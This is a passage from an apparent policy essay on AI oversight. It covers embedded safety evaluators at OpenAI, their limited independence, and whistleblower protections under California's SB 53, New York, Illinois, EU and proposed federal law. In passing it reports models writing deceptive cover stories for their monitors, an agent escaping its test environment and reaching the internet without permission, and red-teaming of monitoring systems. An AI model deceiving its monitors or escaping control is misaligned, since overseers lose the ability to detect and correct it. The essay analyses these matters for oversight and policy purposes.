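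Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's first visit to OpenAI lasts six weeks, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the two organisations intend to follow it with about eight more weeks in early 2027. None of the four organisations seems to have published results from these assessments yet.

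Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams and gives each assessor different terms. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but anyone can check the article's main points against the published terms.

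OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved. These are reasonable points about a first attempt, but Altman had promised employee-like access, and employees can normally message a colleague without asking permission.

The rule on conversations would make it hard for Maya to use Apollo as a reporting channel. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Maya would therefore lose her anonymity before she could discuss her concerns in substance.

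Under terms quoted by Thezvi, Apollo can't publish what even an approved employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These rights to explain what is missing are stronger than those METR and Redwood had in the monitoring exercise, and they may be the best part of the agreements.

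As thezvi notes, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments under the agreements. Homewood and colleagues proposed giving this important task to a compliance reviewer, and it is the closest to what OpenAI's former directors needed.

Anthropic also limits what METR can see, but it had given METR useful access before the pledges. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

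### When an evaluator needs permission

All these evaluators need the company's consent, and the company can end or limit their access without expelling them. It can decline to renew a contract, approve fewer interviews or offer a narrower set of questions next time. An evaluator that expects this may soften its report to keep its access, and readers would not know.

METR acknowledged that pressure, writing that its work relies on good relationships with companies and that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in after future incidents. These considerations affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing, although it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for this admission, which also confirms that the problem is real.

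One reply is that a company would damage its reputation by shutting out a respected evaluator, and there is some evidence for this. OpenAI extended METR's visit twice, the second time in response to gaps METR had noted in a draft. OpenAI may have acted out of scientific curiosity, but it also had reason to avoid a public report in which METR complained of missing data. It kept working with METR after dismissing Korbak.

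Reputation did much less to protect the September pledge. OpenAI offered narrower access two months later, and the agreements went ahead despite critics' complaints. The fear of bad press also restrains a company less when the truth would be worse. If an evaluator were about to find something that could stop a major release, the company might choose a week of bad headlines about access instead.

A contract can help protect evaluators by setting in advance the length of a visit, the data and the rules for publication. OpenAI's protocols include procedures for resolving disputes and a cooling-off period for assessors. But the company still negotiates the terms, and an evaluator that wants another contract is unlikely to sue over the current one. The agreements would protect evaluators better if they lasted several years and only the outside directors could end them early.

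The remaining reply is to require access by law. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blames OpenAI, not METR, for the restrictive terms. The commenter wants investigators to have the kind of access to AI companies that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, has to airlines. They suggest that legislators require investigations of incidents above a certain severity if companies won't grant this access.

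According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says an investigator would need, among other things, to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A law could require all of this, though investigators would need strict security because a leak could help competitors or attackers.

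The legal power to demand information doesn't guarantee cooperation, judging by the California attorney general's complaint about OpenAI's answers to his subpoenas. A regulator may also lack staff who can understand the information it receives, so it might have to hire the same few evaluators. If so, it should pay them itself so that the company can't influence them through fees or future work.

A smaller legal change would make it harder for a company to end an evaluator's access quietly. American listed companies already have to announce when their financial auditor resigns or is dismissed, and disclose certain disagreements with the auditor. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to safety evaluators. OpenAI could still end METR's access, but it would have to announce this within days and say what the two had disagreed about.

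## Which disclosures the law protects

Suppose Maya, the engineer who noticed that a model's monitor had been off for nine days, gets no useful answer from her company and tells a regulator. Her legal protection against being fired for this depends on what she reported, whom she told and whether she is an employee. American whistleblower law best protects employees who report violations of the law to a government agency, but leaving the monitor off may not have been illegal.

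### The gap for lawful dangers

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only by government employees. As Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, private-sector staff generally get federal protection only for reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing. Congress has often added these protections after a scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, and the Dodd-Frank Act followed the financial crisis of 2008.

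Both acts mainly protect people who report that investors were deceived. Sarbanes-Oxley mostly covers staff of listed companies, so it became much more useful to Anthropic's employees when the company went public in November 2026. Dodd-Frank also covers staff of private companies such as OpenAI, but it protects only people who report to the SEC. To be protected for reporting a skipped safety test, an engineer at either company would need reasonable grounds to believe that her employer had also misled investors about it.

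Sayidali and her co-authors imagine an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model might escape its test environment, as happened before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and told a government body. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee, because nothing illegal had happened yet. After the attack, the employee could have reported a suspected computer crime with much more confidence, but too late to prevent the attack.

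California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers every industry. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that she is reporting a breach of the law. She can report to a government agency, someone with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the statute does not cover contractors or reports of dangers that break no law, but New York's equivalent covers both.

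### How California turned promises into duties

California narrowed the gap with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It made some of the companies' safety promises legally binding and lets certain staff report dangers even when no law has been broken.

The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They may not make a materially false or misleading statement about their compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

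This helps an employee whose company starts selling a model after finishing only half of a biological weapons check it had promised. Before 2026, she would have been reporting a broken promise. Now, if the promise is in the company's framework, she can report a breach of California law, and section 1102.5 protects her whether or not she works on safety.

It helps her much less if the framework is vague, as many are. A company can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

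The ban on false statements is not limited to public statements, so it might cover a chief executive who tells the directors that a model has passed a test nobody ran. But the ban applies only to statements by the developer, and a court could well decide that an executive who lies to the board is deceiving the company rather than speaking for it.

### Who can report a lawful danger in California

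Under SB 53, only a "covered employee" is protected when reporting a danger that doesn't involve a violation of the law. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injury caused by losing control of a model, harmful theft of model weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

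LawAI points out that this could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few people on a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, would probably have qualified, but Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, might not have. A court may eventually have to decide who qualifies, and until then an employee can't be sure whether she does.

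She must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

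- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The threshold is hard to apply to harm that may never happen. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 1% chance that a model will help someone kill 10,000 people, and another is almost certain that a different model will contribute to 40 deaths. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths, but this part of SB 53 protects the researcher who discloses it only if a court considers a 1% chance "material". It doesn't protect the second researcher, however good her evidence is, because 40 deaths is below the threshold.

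LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting. It also notes that deaths in separate incidents may not count together, and that the definition excludes cyberattacks of any size in which a person directs the model. New York's general law has no such threshold and can cover serious danger to one person.

### Whom a covered employee can tell

When a danger involves no violation of law, a covered employee can report it to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

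Outside directors are another doubtful case, because they are not employees and don't supervise engineers. An employee who took her evidence straight to one would have to argue that board membership gives a director authority over everyone who works at the company.

Even if the law protects a covered employee's job, officials may be unable to act on her warning. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change what it does. From January 2027 the attorney general must send the legislature a yearly summary of reports from covered employees, which should at least show whether anyone is using the law.

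Staff have a stronger case if they can point to an incident that the company should have reported. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

Some people who spoke to Axios in November 2026 described models that had written deceptive "cover stories" for the people monitoring them. If a model did this outside a test designed to provoke deception, and the deception materially increased a catastrophic risk, the developer had to report it. An employee who reasonably believed the developer had failed to report it could have told the state and been protected by law.

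### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. They must update the reporter every month on the investigation and what they have done in response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report.

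Under this process, Maya would have anonymity and regular replies, and the directors would learn of her concern. She would not be guaranteed an independent investigator or a deadline for the investigation. LawAI points out that the company's own lawyers, or even an executive who might later be the subject of a report, could run the channel. It also notes that SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid the company from trying to identify the person who made a report.

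The quarterly rule also allows long delays. A company could brief its directors in early April and not again until late September. If someone had used such a channel in late May 2026 to report the OpenAI agent that was reaching the internet without permission, the company might lawfully have waited until more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face to tell its directors.

LawAI also found that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53's ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who sincerely misreads a test result could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under that ban if the company identifies and dismisses her.

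An employee who sues benefits from the two-stage test for retaliation. A judge can also order temporary relief before trial if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must consider the "chilling effect" on other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Temporary relief may be the most valuable remedy in SB 53, because winning several years later does little for an employee who has already had to sell her house. If the employee wins, the court can order the company to pay her reasonable legal fees.

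The official penalty for retaliation is a much smaller threat to a company than a lawsuit by the employee. LawAI puts the penalty at up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer.

### New York and Illinois

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 with no whistleblower section. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment signed in March 2026 removed a whistleblower section that covered contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says the section was removed earlier, while the bill was still before the legislature. Davis Polk, another law firm, confirms that the final version has no whistleblower protections.

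The office of Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, told MultiState that New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in the missing section. This argument is stronger in New York than it would be in California, because New York's general law protects contractors and covers reports of dangers that break no law. The RAISE Act will also require large developers to comply with their published frameworks, which gives staff more breaches to report. But the Act doesn't require an anonymous internal channel like California's. MultiState notes that most of the major developers are in California, where staff would usually have to rely on California law.

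Illinois included whistleblower protections in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The act uses California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists enhanced internal reporting duties among the features that distinguish the act from the other two states' laws.

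The new law creates no private right to sue, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. It does amend the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against people who report breaches of the new law in good faith. Employees can already sue under the general act, so they should also be able to sue over retaliation for these reports. Good faith is also easier to show than reasonable cause, because an employee can hold a sincere belief on poor grounds.

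### The European Union

The European Union also ties protection to breaches of the law, but it protects many more people. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers employees, former employees, contractors, shareholders and board members, including non-executive directors. It can also protect relatives. LawAI thinks protecting relatives would be valuable around San Francisco, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

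The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, under Article 87 of the Act. A researcher still can't use it to report a danger that breaks no EU law. But the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so some dangers that would be lawful in most American states may involve a breach of EU law.

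People can report to their employer or directly to an authority. They may go public as a last resort, for example if an authority has not taken appropriate action within the time allowed, normally three months, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, then receive updates and answer questions through an encrypted mailbox. The tool doesn't protect anyone from dismissal. That protection comes from the directive, which each member state implements through its own law. An engineer with a Californian contract could still report anonymously, but she would probably struggle to enforce Irish or French employment law against a company in San Francisco.

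### The proposed federal act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress on 15 May 2025. The bill has not become law, but it would do more than any of the state laws to protect people who report dangers that are not illegal.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It applies to almost any business that pays them for work, not only to developers of the largest models. The original bill already included contractors, although Sayidali and her co-authors say a later version added them.

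An **AI security vulnerability** is a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's directors about weak defences against foreign spies comes close to this definition. The definition does not cover AI agents that break into another company's systems, because nobody acquires the technology in that case.

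An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second kind would close much of the gap in protection for disclosures about dangers that are lawful, since it requires neither a breach of the law nor a minimum number of deaths.

To be protected, an employee would still have to report a failure by the company, not simply a danger. If a researcher found that a model could help make a nerve agent and her managers stopped work on it the same day, she might have no failure to report. If they ignored her for a month, she would have a good case. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin says employees would have to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone broke the law. The bill's wording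 is a little stricter because it requires the employee's belief to be reasonable.

The word "specific" also limits which disclosures the law protects. Coxon's warning that things "could be out of control" by the end of 2027 would probably not have qualified even if he had sent it to a regulator.

The bill covers disclosures to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the US attorney general, and any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, it covers disclosures to supervisors and anyone else working there whom the employee reasonably believes can investigate or deal with the problem. It does not list the press or outside evaluators as recipients.

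**Waivers.** No contract or company policy could remove these rights, and an employer could not force an employee into private arbitration first. If OpenAI's 2024 exit papers had included a promise not to report to Congress, this clause would have barred the company from enforcing it.

The employee would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary issued no final decision within 180 days, and the employee hadn't caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The contributing-factor test would apply.

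Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as giving people six years to file a claim, but that limit applies to the lawsuit. The first complaint would follow the procedure in an aviation safety law, which normally allows only 90 days. An employee who waited a year before seeing a lawyer might therefore miss the first deadline and never reach court.

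**Remedies.** Under the bill, an employee who won would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. If she lost $400,000 in pay and thought she had an even chance of winning, she could expect an average of $400,000 in back pay before interest, which would match her loss. If the award were only her lost pay, she would be $200,000 short on average. The bill offers no cash reward for reporting.

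### Grassley's attempt to pass the bill

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chair, Bill Cassidy, urging him to support the bill, according to Senator Chuck Grassley's office (*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

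Legal 500 reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026. This procedure lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote, but one senator can stop it by objecting. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. Legal 500 doesn't name an objector, so it's hard to tell whether the obstacle was the bill itself or an unrelated dispute.

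If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The next House will include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists AI whistleblower protections among his proposals, but notes that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The bill's original sponsors came from both parties, which should help its chances.

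### Whether to widen the bill

AIWI, the whistleblower nonprofit, wants Congress to strengthen the bill. One of its proposals would forbid employers to impede or discourage protected reports, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 does for reports about securities law. Under the bill's existing clause, a promise not to report would be unenforceable, but a company could still write one into a contract and hope the employee believed it was binding. OpenAI's exit papers show that a threat can deter employees even if the company never carries it out.

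An employer could object that a ban on "discouraging" reports is too vague, because it is unclear whether a manager who reminds her team not to discuss a model's design with outsiders is discouraging them from calling a regulator. Congress could address this by letting companies restrict the sharing of technical information as long as they state clearly that staff may take it to the government. Companies have continued to use non-disclosure agreements under the SEC's rule, which has been in force since 2011.

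AIWI also wants courts to be able to order relief as soon as there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation. The best argument against this is that a judge might return someone suspected of stealing model weights to a job with access to them, but the judge could instead order the company to keep paying her without restoring her access. California's version also lets companies discipline people for unrelated conduct while an order is in force.

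The hardest proposal to settle would protect employees who go public when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Nobody can take back a published secret, and competitors and foreign governments will read it too. The employee would also judge for herself whether the danger was imminent, perhaps while angry with her manager. These are good reasons to keep this protection narrow. For example, Congress could protect a statement that a company had released a model without finishing a promised test, but not publication of the model's design.

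There is also a political case against widening the bill, since every addition gives someone a new reason to object and the narrower version has already failed to pass by unanimous consent. If a stronger bill would take another three years, staff might be better off with the present one now. Sayidali and her co-authors argue for getting the details right at the start, because the protections that followed Enron and the financial crisis needed later improvement. But that history also suggests that Congress can improve an imperfect law, and private-sector staff currently have no federal law of this kind. The ban on impeding reports seems worth a short delay, but the exception for going public probably isn't worth losing the bill.

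### Three disclosures under each law

The table shows how these laws apply to three people. A director tells a podcast that the board received false safety reports. A researcher tells an outside evaluator about a danger that breaks no law. A former employee tells a regulator that the company breached its published safety framework.

| Law | Director and podcast | Researcher and evaluator | Former employee and regulator |
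|---|---|---|---|
| Federal investor protection law | No | No | Only if she reasonably believes the breach deceived investors, and she tells the SEC |
| California, including SB 53 | No | No | The breach and the regulator qualify, but SB 53 doesn't mention former employees |
| New York | No | No | Probably, once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois | No | No | The breach qualifies from January 2027, but her position after leaving is less clear |
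| European Union | Only as a last resort, and only for a breach of EU law | No | Yes, if the company also breached the AI Act and a member state's law covers her |
| Proposed federal act | No | No | Only if the company also broke federal law or failed to respond properly to a serious danger |

A breach of the company's framework would not in itself give the former employee a claim under the proposed federal act, because the framework is binding under state law. She could probably still argue that skipping a promised biological weapons test was a failure to respond to a serious danger, but if the company only published a report late, she would have to rely on state law.

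None of the laws lists evaluators among the people to whom staff may report. This would be a problem for Korbak and Balesni if they sued OpenAI over their contacts with Ryan Greenblatt. They might do better relying on what they say they told directors and senior executives. SB 53 could protect a conversation with an executive who had authority over them if it concerned a catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reply that it dismissed them for the messages to Greenblatt, not for that conversation. An AI company could reduce the risk to other staff who contact its evaluator by making the evaluator part of its official reporting process.

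### Directors, contractors and the press

Whistleblower laws mostly forbid employers to dismiss, demote or harass people for speaking out, but an outside director is not an employee. She risks losing her board seat, or being sued for defamation or for revealing the board's confidential business. If Helen Toner had been sued over the accusations she made on a podcast in 2024, her main defence would have been that they were true.

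A director who is also an employee can claim protection as an employee. Ilya Sutskever, for example, could have done so if OpenAI had dismissed him as chief scientist over his memo to the board. But he would have needed reasonable cause to believe that Altman had broken a law, and lying to colleagues is often lawful.

A law could protect directors' disclosures to regulators without protecting their interviews. There is a case for leaving directors out entirely, because they already have powers that employees lack, and a board can't discuss anything frankly if each member may repeat it in an interview. But neither reason explains why a director who has lost a vote should risk a lawsuit for telling a regulator that the chief executive gave the board false safety reports.

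Contractors do safety work that employees might otherwise do, such as trying to make a model misbehave before release. California's SB 53 once covered them, but lawmakers removed them from it, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. LawAI thinks that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is an employee. The proposed federal act would protect contractors whether or not they count as employees.

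Even then, staff of outside evaluators would often remain unprotected. Under the federal bill, an employer is someone who pays the covered individual for work, and METR took no payment for its investigation at OpenAI. If a company ended METR's access because a METR researcher had spoken to Congress, the researcher would still have her job, and the bill would probably give her no claim against the company.

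None of the American laws discussed here specifically protects an employee who takes a concern to the press. In California, judges cannot hold reporters in contempt for refusing to name a source, but this does not stop a company from looking for the source among its own staff. Talking to a reporter can also weaken the position of an employee who has already gone to a regulator. The company is not allowed to dismiss her for reporting to the regulator, but it can argue that it would have dismissed her for the interview alone.
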